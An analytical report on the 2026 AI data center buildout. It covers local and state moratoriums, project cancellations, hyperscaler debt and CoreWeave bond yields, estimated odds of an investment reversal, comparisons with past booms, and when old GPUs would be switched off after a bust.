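New York imposed the first statewide data center moratorium on July 14, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. It lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year, but Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected investment at $10 billion. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold, but the Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto it.

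Maine fell one House vote short of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). An Ohio campaign to ban data centers above 25 megawatts missed its July deadline for signatures and now aims for the November 2027 ballot. By October, Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) also listed Texas among the states with a moratorium.

Developers can't expect much help from Congress. In September the House passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the full cost of their electricity (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked a bill with a similar aim at the end of that month (Sivak and Merino, *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*, 2026). Both bills concern who pays for power, and neither would override local bans. A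 House bill from Representative Rob Bresnahan would protect towns from lawsuits when they refuse a data center (Ripon Advance, *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development*, 2026). A national moratorium also has few supporters (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

States could override their towns, as some have done to get housing built. According to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), this is unlikely because data centers are so unpopular.

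### A planned site: DeForest, Wisconsin

QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone, wanted to build a $12 billion, one-gigawatt campus on about 1,600 acres near DeForest, a village of 12,000 people. The village first had to annex the land from a neighboring town. Village staff began meeting QTS and the local utility, Alliant Energy, in March 2025, seven months before they announced the proposal.

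*Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026) describes the unusually good terms the village negotiated. QTS would have paid property tax on at least $1.2 billion of value for 15 years, about $12 million a year, and spent $50 million on community projects. It would also have paid for the power equipment serving the campus and bought nearby homes seriously harmed by the project at 110% or more of their assessed value. If the data center had closed, the village could have taken over the site.

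Opposition grew anyway, and in late January 2026 village staff declared the project "not feasible", according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). The village administrator, Bill Chang, said that "the politics got too loud too fast." *DeForest data center project officially rejected* (In Business Madison) reports that the board voted unanimously to reject the annexation, but Kertscher writes that the village never voted on it.

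QTS lost far less than $12 billion, because it had not built anything. The Village of DeForest's *DeForest Pre Annexation Agreement Draft* does not make clear whether QTS had contracted to buy the land or only intended to. QTS had bought renewable energy credits for 750 megawatts, which it could probably use or sell elsewhere.

As a rough example, suppose a ban stops a project at this stage, after the developer has spent $20 million on land options, $40 million on design and permits, and $60 million on deposits for transformers and generators. If the developer can use the equipment at another site and sell the land options for $10 million, it loses $50 million, or about 0.6% of the cost of the $8.2 billion campus in the earlier example. The loss would be larger if the equipment fitted only that site.

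### A half-built site: Clarksville, Arkansas

Serverfarm began building a $6.6 billion data center in Clarksville in early 2026. One resident, Karen Fawley, had heard about the plan in passing two years before. In January, she watched from a hospital window as crews cleared a wooded hillside (Platt 2026, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*).

In July the city council approved up to $50 billion of bonds for equipment and improvements and up to $5 billion for land. Opponents forced a referendum on both by collecting 425 signatures on each of two petitions. Voters approved the bonds (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*), so the project kept its financing. The $55 billion limit is more than eight times the project's announced cost and seems to leave room for later phases or new equipment.

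The measures weren't about whether Serverfarm could build the data center. Once a developer has done substantial work, courts in most US states let it finish what a valid permit covers, but that protection may not extend to later phases that still need approval. New York's moratorium, for example, covers expansions as well as new sites. According to MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, it exempts only projects whose state permit applications were complete before the order took effect.

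Losing the later phases can bankrupt the first one. Suppose a developer plans five 200-megawatt phases, borrows the full cost of the buildings and power infrastructure, and builds the grid connection for all five at the start. A ban then stops the last four. The table uses the costs from the earlier example and assumes the same margin over debt payments as at Meta's Hyperion campus.

| | Five phases | First phase only |
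|---|---|---|
| Debt for buildings | $11 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Debt for power infrastructure | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Debt per megawatt | $13 million | $21 million |
| Cash available for every $1 due | $1.12 | $0.69 |

Even if the first phase is full and its tenant pays on time, the rent no longer covers the debt. The developer might also owe minimum payments for electricity it can't use. Lenders can reduce this risk by financing each phase separately, and developers can reduce it by getting approval for the whole campus before borrowing.

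### A finished site: Orangeburg, New York

DataBank runs a data center in Orangeburg, in the town of Orangetown, and wants to expand it. New York's moratorium doesn't apply because the site is below 50 megawatts. Orangetown is considering its own moratorium, but the Rockland County Business Journal reports that it would not affect the expansion either. Larger existing sites in the state can also keep running because the state's order excludes existing facilities and permits, according to EC&M's *New York Imposes First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

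Some measures restrict the growth of finished sites. The proposal in Hollis covers expansions as well as new data centers, and its threshold is only 2,500 square feet, including access roads and parking lots.

An existing site may gain value if nobody can build a competing one nearby. The 200-megawatt campus in the earlier example holds about 84,000 GPUs. At the $3.33 an hour that SpaceX used in its prospectus, a fully used GPU earns about $1.37 an hour beyond the cost of its hardware, power and share of the building and a 10% return. Opening the campus a year sooner could therefore be worth up to $1 billion, before the cost of staff, repairs and other equipment. That is almost 40% of the cost of the building and power infrastructure. An owner with an approved site could capture part of that value by charging a tenant more.

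This extra value would disappear if rents fell to about $1.96 an hour, and in a glut even a scarce permit might be worth very little. Permission to build also isn't worth much without a grid connection.

### How much capacity bans have stopped

Heatmap News, using its data service Heatmap Pro, found that developers canceled at least $260 billion of data centers in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the third quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion for the same quarter. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped by opposition that quarter, up from seven a year earlier. The trackers agree that cancellations are rising but differ considerably on their value, partly because only about 60% of projects disclose their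 value.

It is also hard to convert the dollars into capacity. A campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt with its chips, but only $13 billion without them. QTS's $12 billion for one gigawatt is close to the lower figure, so some announced values probably leave out the chips. Heatmap News puts the investment now facing opposition at roughly $1 trillion and finds that about half of the projects that met opposition in 2026 were eventually canceled. If developers canceled half of the $1 trillion, the capacity lost would be:

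| | If values include chips | If values exclude chips |
|---|---|---|
| $260 billion already canceled | 6 gigawatts | 20 gigawatts |
| $500 billion, half of what faces opposition | 12 gigawatts | 38 gigawatts |

By comparison, opposition stopped 25 projects with 4.7 gigawatts of demand in all of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

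Delays are more common but harder to measure. Data Center Watch counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. It counted 45 worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A project delayed across both quarters could be counted twice, so adding the figures may overstate the total.

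Local opposition is also only one of several causes of delays and cancellations. The research firm Sightline Climate expected up to half of the projects due in 2026 to be late because of power constraints, grid equipment shortages and opposition together. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that 47 large projects had fallen through by October, and also mentions high interest rates and weak bond markets. In December 2025, for example, Blue Owl declined to finance a $10 billion project in Michigan. A developer that can't find a tenant or a loan may give up once residents object, and a tracker could then list local opposition as the cause.

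McDonald forecasts that about 73 gigawatts of announced projects will not be running by 2030, mainly because of physical shortages. Developers have canceled 6 to 20 gigawatts in 2026 after opposition, which equals roughly a tenth to a quarter of that shortfall, although the two estimates cover different projects.

### Whether projects move or disappear

A canceled project may reappear somewhere else. After QTS ended its bid to build in DeForest, Alliant offered to help it look at other sites in Wisconsin and Iowa, according to Particle's *QTS Ends $12 Billion DeForest Data Center Bid*. This is only weak evidence that the project will move, and cancellation totals don't show how many developers eventually build elsewhere.

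Bans probably reduce national capacity by less than the total capacity of the cancelled projects, at least for now. Chips, transformers and skilled workers are scarce, so when one town stops a project, another project can use them sooner. But the developer of the stopped project has to find new land, apply for new permits and rejoin the queue for a grid connection. Suppose bans stop 10 gigawatts this year and developers rebuild 7 of them elsewhere two years later. If no other project fills the gap, national capacity is 10 gigawatts lower for two years and 3 gigawatts lower after that.

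Moving a project to another site will become harder if restrictions keep spreading. The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, across 49 states. Data Center Watch (2026) observed in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that by September some governments were adopting moratoriums before anyone had proposed a data center. A statewide ban also removes many alternative sites at once. New York had nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in its grid queue in May, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026), though many of these may be speculative.

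The hyperscalers' spending has continued to rise despite the cancellations. Heatmap News compares the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion they are spending this year, but developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years. If bans did eventually cut construction, finished data centers would face less competition and could be less likely to be stranded, whereas a fall in demand would leave them with fewer customers.

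Companies that already hold approved sites with power would benefit most. Many of them are large, and large developers can also pursue several locations at once and pay for a package like the one QTS offered. But 25-megawatt limits could hurt hyperscalers most because they build the largest campuses, while a smaller operator such as DataBank can expand below New York's threshold. A lab that rents its compute would probably pay the site's owner more because of the scarcity.

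## How likely an investment reversal is

Local bans can stop individual projects, but national spending would fall only if the largest companies cut back or investors stopped funding them. Since June 2026 investors have become much more reluctant to lend to weaker AI companies, but the hyperscalers have kept raising money. Analysts still expect the hyperscalers to spend more in 2027.

The likelihoods below refer to the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure. Slower growth means spending rises by more than 10%, but by less than it did in 2026. A plateau means spending stays within 10% of the previous year's level. A reversal means it falls by more than 10% and doesn't recover the following year.

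### Credit markets from June to September

Borrowing was still getting cheaper at the start of the summer. In June the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds (bonds rated below investment grade) at 7% to pay for a CoreWeave data center. It had paid 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). June was also the year's busiest month for AI debt, with $113 billion issued worldwide.

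Investors grew more worried in July. The Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said outperformed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and chip stocks fell. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's bonds were trading at yields comparable to those of junk bonds. The price of insurance against an Oracle default reached a record high. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) linked the rise to fears that cheap Chinese models would make computing less profitable to sell. S&P also cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade.

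By September the doubts had spread to other large companies. According to a headline on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, the asset manager Apollo warned that default insurance on hyperscalers now cost 0.6 percentage points more than insurance on banks, when the two used to cost the same. That is an extra $60,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. But BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reports that investors were bidding eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial companies that same month, so they were worried about AI borrowers in particular.

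Banks also struggled to sell about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data center project in New Mexico. *AI債務市場急凍* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that dealers quoted the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, and cites construction delays, Oracle's growing debts and doubts about the site's power supply. If the banks had sold all the loans at 90 cents, they would have lost $1.8 billion.

### The fall in debt issuance

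AI debt issuance fell to $23 billion in September, 80% below June. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cites the Financial Times for both figures. *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来* (高) gives the same figures in an account of Morgan Stanley's research, so they may well come from a single count.

The comparison exaggerates the change because it starts from June, the highest month of the year. Companies issued $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $52 billion a month, and September was 56% below that average. September was the second-lowest month of the year, and the lowest came before the June peak, so one weak month is poor evidence of a lasting decline.

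Morgan Stanley said borrowing paused in September because companies had borrowed early in the year, data centers faced political and regulatory resistance, and higher interest rates had forced some projects to renegotiate their terms. AI companies sold no investment-grade bonds in the US that month, but Amazon raised £4.25 billion and SoftBank sold about $10 billion of junk bonds. Morgan Stanley arranges AI loans, which gives it a reason to be optimistic, but its forecast that borrowing would recover in the fourth quarter has so far been right.

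### What a 15% yield means

CoreWeave had the worst October of the large AI borrowers. On October 14 its shares fell about 15.5% and the yield on one of its bonds rose above 15% (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). The average junk bond yielded 8.41% that day (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*). By November 6 CoreWeave's yield had passed 16%, and insuring its debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*).

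CoreWeave sold the bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield rose later, as investors resold the bonds to one another at lower prices. A bond that pays 9.625% a year and matures in July 2032 yields 15% when its price is about 80 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave's interest payments on the bonds stay the same, but it would probably have to offer close to the new yield to sell more of the same kind.

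A yield can be converted into a rough probability of default:

yearly default rate ≈ extra yield over government bonds ÷ share of the money lost in a default

If government bonds yield 5% and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, CoreWeave's extra yield of 10 percentage points implies a default rate of about 17% a year. Over the five and three-quarter years until the bond matures, the probability of default is

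1 − e^(−0.167 × 5.75) ≈ 62%

This agrees with a New York Times estimate, cited by Parekh, that bond investors saw a more than 60% chance of CoreWeave missing its obligations. The true chance is probably lower, because investors also want to be paid for bearing risk and for holding a bond that may be hard to sell. If half of the extra yield is payment for those things, the probability drops to 38%. CoreWeave could default without causing an investment reversal. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, which the hyperscalers spend in about 16 days.

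Interest rates were part of the problem. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5.30% on October 14, after a report of higher inflation. In *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, Ma (2026) reports that Dan Greenhaus of Solus Alternative Asset Management said another 0.25 or 0.5 percentage points might be the breaking point for AI borrowers. An extra half point adds only about 2 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour that SpaceX valued at $3.33. If such a small increase did stop construction, the cause would more likely be lenders' loss of confidence than the added interest cost.

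### Borrowing since late October

Large companies then raised a lot of money very quickly. Ma reported on November 2 that Microsoft had raised $25 billion in debt and that Oracle planned to sell $20 billion of stocks and bonds, in addition to SpaceX's $40 billion of borrowing and Meta's planned $95 billion share sale. The Microsoft figure is uncertain because *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) names Microsoft as the only major hyperscaler that issued no debt in 2026.

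*The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that four companies raised $50 billion and €15 billion from October 29 to November 5. The dollar amount alone was more than twice the AI debt issued worldwide in September. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives that total for the year to late November. If its count is comparable with Morgan Stanley's, companies issued about $133 billion in October and November, or $66 billion a month, above the average for January to September.

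Weaker borrowers had less success. OpenAI had secured only about $11 billion of the $30 billion it originally hoped to raise in a funding round. A large European bank told Bloomberg that it was close to its limit on lending to the technology sector. Investment-grade data center bonds in the US were yielding as much as 7.2%, and insurance against default by Meta and Oracle had become much more expensive, according to *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董, 2026).

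In December CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion for six years at 3 percentage points above a benchmark rate. The loan is rated investment grade, although CoreWeave is not, because the collateral is chips that CoreWeave is using to serve Meta. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) puts investors' orders at more than $10 billion, while EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) puts them at more than $8 billion. Either way, investors wanted to lend about twice what CoreWeave asked for.

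Lenders have therefore become more selective, but they have not withdrawn from AI. Brill, who manages investment-grade company bonds for Invesco, says they now prefer completed projects, faster repayment and more collateral. Invesco's funds may hold the debt of the companies involved. The extra yield on investment-grade company bonds as a whole was still below 0.8 percentage points at the end of November, so the stress had not spread to other industries.

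### Whether a credit freeze would be enough

Even a complete halt in lending might produce a plateau instead of a reversal. Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. If their planned spending for 2027 is $1.05 trillion, that shortfall implies that their businesses would bring in about $850 billion. That would let them spend slightly more than in 2026 without raising new money, provided they paid no dividends.

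The total hides large differences between companies. In the quarter that ended in September, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to Moltzen. Without savings or new funding, Amazon would have had to cut that spending by 45%, and Oracle by 19%. Neoclouds would have to cut much more, since they depend on loans for most of their purchases.

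The hyperscalers have room to borrow more if lenders are willing. Their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. Morgan Stanley calculates that the strongest four owe only about 1.3 times their yearly earnings. Still, they depend on lenders much more than they did. Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* reports that hyperscalers issued an average of $28 billion of debt a year from 2021 to 2024, and $121 billion in 2025. Mills writes that debt now pays for a third of AI capital spending, but the figure comes from a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027.

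A freeze would do more damage if it also reduced revenue. Labs pay for some of their computing with investors' money, so the hyperscalers' $850 billion would shrink if labs could no longer raise funds. A large reversal would therefore probably happen only if credit were scarce and sales were disappointing, or if the hyperscalers decided that more capacity was no longer worth buying.

### Spending plans for 2027

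Hyperscalers usually give firm guidance for the new year when they report results in January and February. The totals available in early December are analysts' forecasts:

| Forecast for 2027 | Companies covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $1 trillion |
| Wachter and Wachter | The same four and Oracle | $1.09 trillion |
| Analysts' consensus, cited by Morgan Stanley | The same five and SpaceX | $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion |
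| Morgan Stanley | The same five and SpaceX | $1.4 trillion |

All of these would be increases, but even Morgan Stanley's forecast implies growth of at most about 75%, down from roughly 100% in 2026. Bloomberg's analysts expect a wider group that includes neoclouds to spend almost $4.5 trillion over the next three years, according to 董. That averages $1.5 trillion a year, which is inconsistent with an early reversal. However, analysts tend to base forecasts on what companies tell them, so they are likely to miss a sudden change of plan.

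Contracts would slow a fall in investment but could not prevent one. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes. That sum includes debt and commitments that fall due over many years, so it cannot be compared with one year's capital expenditure.

Suppose the $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments Morgan Stanley counted in August falls due evenly over four years. That would be $425 billion a year, or about 40% of the spending analysts expect in 2027. The hyperscalers could still cut their spending to $500 billion a year without breaking a contract. The cut would mostly affect projects they had not yet ordered, and companies can sometimes pay to cancel or postpone orders they have already placed.

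### What the published forecasts predict

Several prominent warnings are about events other than a reversal. The research firm Gartner, for example, estimates that if companies keep investing at the current pace, they could have to write down more than $4 trillion of stranded AI infrastructure by the end of 2032. The BIS gave no probability for the long bust it warned about.

Gartner argues that returns will disappoint because data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, and it expects AI to bring in at most $3.6 trillion. This comparison is harsh on equipment bought in 2029 or 2030, which will have had little time to earn anything by then. It also assumes that sales growth will slow sharply. If the leading labs' revenue reached $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027, as recent growth implies, and then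 stopped growing, they alone would take in $3 trillion from 2028 to 2030.

Other analysts expect spending to keep rising. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, thinks AI investment will continue through 2027 despite higher interest rates. Parekh expects companies to build everything they have planned, but more slowly. Brill also forecasts slower growth, followed by less borrowing from 2028.

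None of these forecasts gives a probability that hyperscalers' spending will fall. The closest available estimate is the price of CoreWeave's bonds, which measures the risk at only one weak company.

The failure of past warnings is also a reason for caution about new ones. Ma's list of false alarms includes the release of DeepSeek's cheap model in early 2025, Sam Altman's admission that there was an AI bubble, Burry's bets against AI companies, and the war in Iran. Greenhaus also suggested that investors had already seen many such warnings. Bad headlines are therefore a weak signal of a reversal, but the boom could still end, since long booms produce false alarms before they do.

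### How earlier booms ended

US spending on canals, railroads, electrification and telecommunications fell steeply at the end of each boom. The figures below are approximate, and the railroad figures are in miles of new track because yearly spending is harder to measure.

| Boom | Later fall | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | Construction nearly stopped in the early 1840s | States could no longer sell their bonds |
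| Railroads, early 1870s | From 7,400 miles a year to 1,700 in 1875 | A bank that sold railroad bonds, Jay Cooke & Company, failed in 1873 |
| Railroads, 1882 | From 11,600 miles to 3,000 in 1885 | Price wars between competing lines |
| Railroads, 1887 | From 12,900 miles to 5,200 in 1889 | Price wars and new federal regulation |
| Electrification | Utilities' construction spending fell by more than three-quarters from 1930 to 1933 | The Great Depression |
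| Telecommunications | Capital spending fell by about half from 2000 to 2003 | Share prices fell and new companies could not refinance |

AI investment has averaged a larger share of GDP than investment in these earlier booms, although railroad investment was higher in its peak years. But the size of a boom predicts poorly how far investment will fall. Electrification investment reached only about 0.5% of GDP, according to Parekh, but had one of the deepest falls because the Depression hit every industry at once.

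Railroads are the best guide to how often reversals happen. Track construction had three large falls between 1870 and 1890, so the chance of a new one starting was 15% a year, or 39% over three years. However, a new fall can start only while construction is growing, which it did in about half of those years. Counting only those years doubles the chance to 30% a year, or 66% over three years.

These rates probably overstate the risk to AI. Railroads depended on outside investors for most of their money, while the hyperscalers can still pay for most of their spending from their own businesses. Historians also write more about booms that ended in disaster. If the four booms in the table were the famous ones among 16 large waves of investment, and the other 12 leveled off gently, the share that ended in a reversal would be 25% instead of 100%. Nobody has a complete list of these waves, and the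 share would depend on how large a wave has to be to count. The three railroad falls also aren't independent, since they happened to the same industry under similar laws.

### Estimated likelihoods

The evidence supports rough estimates for 2027 and for the three years to the end of 2029:

| Outcome | 2027 compared with 2026 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues, but more slowly than in 2026 | 80% | 40% |
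| Plateau, without a reversal | 13% | 25% |
| Reversal begins | 7% | 35% |

These numbers are judgments, and ranges of 5 to 10% for a reversal in 2027 and 25 to 50% for one by the end of 2029 would be equally reasonable. The estimate for 2027 is well below the railroad rates because the hyperscalers have signed large contracts, customers want more computing than they can get, and analysts expect spending to rise by at least a quarter.

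The risk grows after 2027 as those contracts run down and the new capacity opens. A 7% chance in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 18% in 2029 give a combined probability of

1 − (0.93 × 0.85 × 0.82) ≈ 35%

Companies could also cut spending because they had bought enough infrastructure, as in Wachter and Wachter's case with no further boom. That would still be a reversal and would hurt chipmakers and construction companies, but it would strand far fewer data centers than a lack of customers would.

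### What would change the estimates

The hyperscalers' guidance in January and February matters most. If a company is five times as likely to plan lower spending for 2027 when a general reversal is coming as when one isn't, one such announcement would raise the estimate for 2027 from 7% to about 27%. Another bad week for CoreWeave's bonds should count for much less, since investors have seen many similar scares. If such a week were only one and a half times as likely before a reversal, it would raise the estimate from 7% to 10%.

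Borrowing costs would be a stronger warning if they rose sharply for Amazon, Alphabet or Microsoft as well as for Oracle and the neoclouds. Three or four consecutive months of issuance near September's $23 billion would be much more worrying than one, particularly if companies had tried to sell bonds and failed.

Falling rents on new GPUs or a sharp slowdown in lab revenue would raise the three-year estimate more than the one-year estimate, because hyperscalers would still have to pay for equipment they had already ordered. If rents stayed near $3.33 an hour through 2027 while the new capacity opened, a reversal by the end of 2029 would look less likely, perhaps 20 to 25%.

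## What happens to chips, buildings and power plants after a bust

If spending on AI infrastructure fell sharply, most of the equipment already installed would probably stay in use. The effect on the labs would depend on how cheap computing became, how long the surplus lasted and who owned the equipment afterward. The telecommunications bust after 2000 and the gas-plant bust soon after provide some evidence about what would happen.

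### When an owner would switch a chip off

Once the owner has paid for a chip, it makes sense to keep it running as long as

rent > costs that stop when the owner switches the chip off

The GPU in the earlier example had to earn $1.27 an hour to recover its capital cost and another $0.17 an hour to cover electricity. The table adds the other costs of running it at the 200-megawatt campus, which has about 84,000 GPUs.

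| Running cost | Assumption | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.17 |
| Maintenance | 3% of the purchase price a year | $0.19 |
| Staff | 100 people at $150,000 a year | $0.02 |
| Property tax, insurance and security | $30 million a year | $0.04 |
| Total | | $0.42 |

The maintenance rate comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the cost of running AI models. The staff and site costs are illustrative. The owner of a closed campus must still insure it and pay tax on it, so closing it saves only about 38 cents per GPU-hour.

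The true shutdown price could be lower or higher. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the operating cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at about $1 billion a year, or 27 cents per GPU-hour. But the Bernstein analysis in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* uses an electricity price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would raise the shutdown price to about 57 cents per GPU-hour.

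At a shutdown price of 38 cents, the $3.33 rent that SpaceX used in its prospectus could fall by 89% before the owner switched the GPU off. Some current rents are much higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rent of $10.85 an hour for Nvidia's B300. That rent would have to fall by 96% to reach the same shutdown price.

Owners might shut GPUs down sooner if they couldn't find enough customers. At the 60-cent rent in the earlier example, a busy GPU earns 43 cents an hour after electricity. Maintenance and staff cost 21 cents an hour whether or not the GPU is busy, so it has to be busy about half the time to be worth keeping.

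An operator that leases its building also has rent to pay. Meta's rent for Hyperion works out to about 40 cents per GPU-hour if the campus is full. An operator with that rent could keep running if it earned 38 cents per GPU-hour until the lease expired, but it would need about 78 cents to justify renewing. The landlord might then cut the rent to avoid having an empty building.

### When newer chips push out old ones

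Old chips can also become unprofitable because new ones do the same work more cheaply. Suppose a new GPU costs the same to buy and run as the old one but does k times as much work. With a 10% return on its purchase price, it needs $2.05 an hour, made up of $1.67 for capital and $0.38 for running costs. Competition can then push the old GPU's rent down to $2.05 ÷ k. The old GPU is no longer worth running when

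$2.05 ÷ k < $0.38

which means k has to be more than about 5.4.

Two generations of improvement nearly reach that threshold. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia's B200 processed text with a small language model about five times as fast as the A100, which came out in 2020. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every two years, so at that pace an old chip would reach the threshold after a little more than four years. It would take longer if new chips cost more, as they usually do.

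An owner who has run out of power will replace chips sooner, because each old GPU takes up electricity that a new one could use. Replacement then pays when

(k − 1) × old GPU's rent > $1.67

| Rent on the old GPU | Work a new GPU must do, compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| $3.33 | 1.5 times as much |
| $2.00 | 1.8 times as much |
| $0.60 | 3.8 times as much |

During a boom, one new generation of chips can justify replacing a chip that still works well, but after a bust, low rents and spare power would keep the same chip in use for longer.

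Cao and colleagues tested how long old chips could stay useful by building a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a chip from 2018, and running it for a year. Fifty-eight incidents interrupted service, but only eight required new parts. Whether the cluster was worth running depended on the model. At US electricity prices, it could run a small model for much less than a B200 could, counting chips and electricity over three years. With a larger model, electricity alone cost the old cluster $0.20 per million tokens, while the B200's chips and electricity together cost $0.18.

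Other owners also keep chips longer than the usual accounting lives. Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, uses its GPUs intensively for five or six years and then moves them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). CoreWeave started by renting out GPUs that its founders had bought to mine cryptocurrency before that market collapsed, according to Neuron Makers.

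### Unused fiber after 2000

Telecommunications companies built far more capacity than their customers needed. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of US long-distance fiber grew fivefold, and new equipment let each fiber carry 100 times as much data. Total capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*. If capacity had matched demand at the end of 1997, it would have been 125 times demand by the end of 2001. At the growth rate of those four years, demand would take 14 years to catch up. Even if demand doubled every year, as internet traffic was doing, it would take seven years.

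Estimates from the time of the crash put the share of fiber that was "dark", or carrying no data, at 95% (The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002)) or 97.5% (TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*). These figures overstate the waste, because companies lay many spare fibers to avoid digging up the street again. But prices also collapsed. Deseret News reported that the price of a ten-year contract for one type of line fell 85%, from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. An 85% fall would cut the price of a $3.33 GPU-hour to about 50 cents, which is still above the shutdown price.

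More than 60 telecommunications companies went bankrupt, according to Communications of the ACM. Bankruptcy didn't necessarily interrupt service. 360networks, one of the failed companies, told Light Reading that it had dropped some unused routes but had not switched off any that were carrying data.

Buyers paid very little for the networks. Global Crossing's network had cost $15 billion to build, but the asking price was $1.4 billion by the time Palazzo wrote *“Monster” Telecom Network Draining Oceans of Capital*. In 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized company. Level 3, an American carrier that had survived the crash and bought assets from several failed competitors, acquired Global Crossing in 2011. Ownership became more concentrated, but only after an outside investor had held the network for eight years.

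Companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade after the crash. Wang and Chen conclude that the fiber laid before the crash was eventually useful but that its financing and timing were often wrong. Chips don't last long enough for a similar wait. A GPU bought at the peak would have reached the end of its five-year accounting life before the wait was over, even on the shorter estimate of seven years. A grid connection is more like fiber, because its owner can attach better equipment to it later.

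### Gas plants sold at a discount

The gas plants of the early 2000s lost money for similar reasons. Many were merchant plants, which sold electricity at market prices and had no regulated customers to cover their costs. In *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, the electricity researcher Jeremy Platt expected companies to add 290,000 megawatts in the ten years from 1998. High gas prices, excess capacity and the collapse of the energy trader Enron in December 2001 then ended the boom.

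A typical efficient plant needed to earn about $39 to $55 a year per kilowatt of capacity, after buying fuel, to pay its debts, according to IJGlobal's *Mind the gap*. It needed $80 to $90 to give its shareholders a normal return. A plant earning $30 would default but would still be worth running if the $30 covered its staff and maintenance.

Power plants were slow to sell. Companies that had been buying them in 2001, including Calpine and Mirant, were trying to sell them a year later (projectfinance.law, *Project Sales*). *US Fire Sale* (Martin, 2003) reported that the expected wave of sales had still not come because owners wanted much more than buyers would pay. Many lenders extended their loans and waited.

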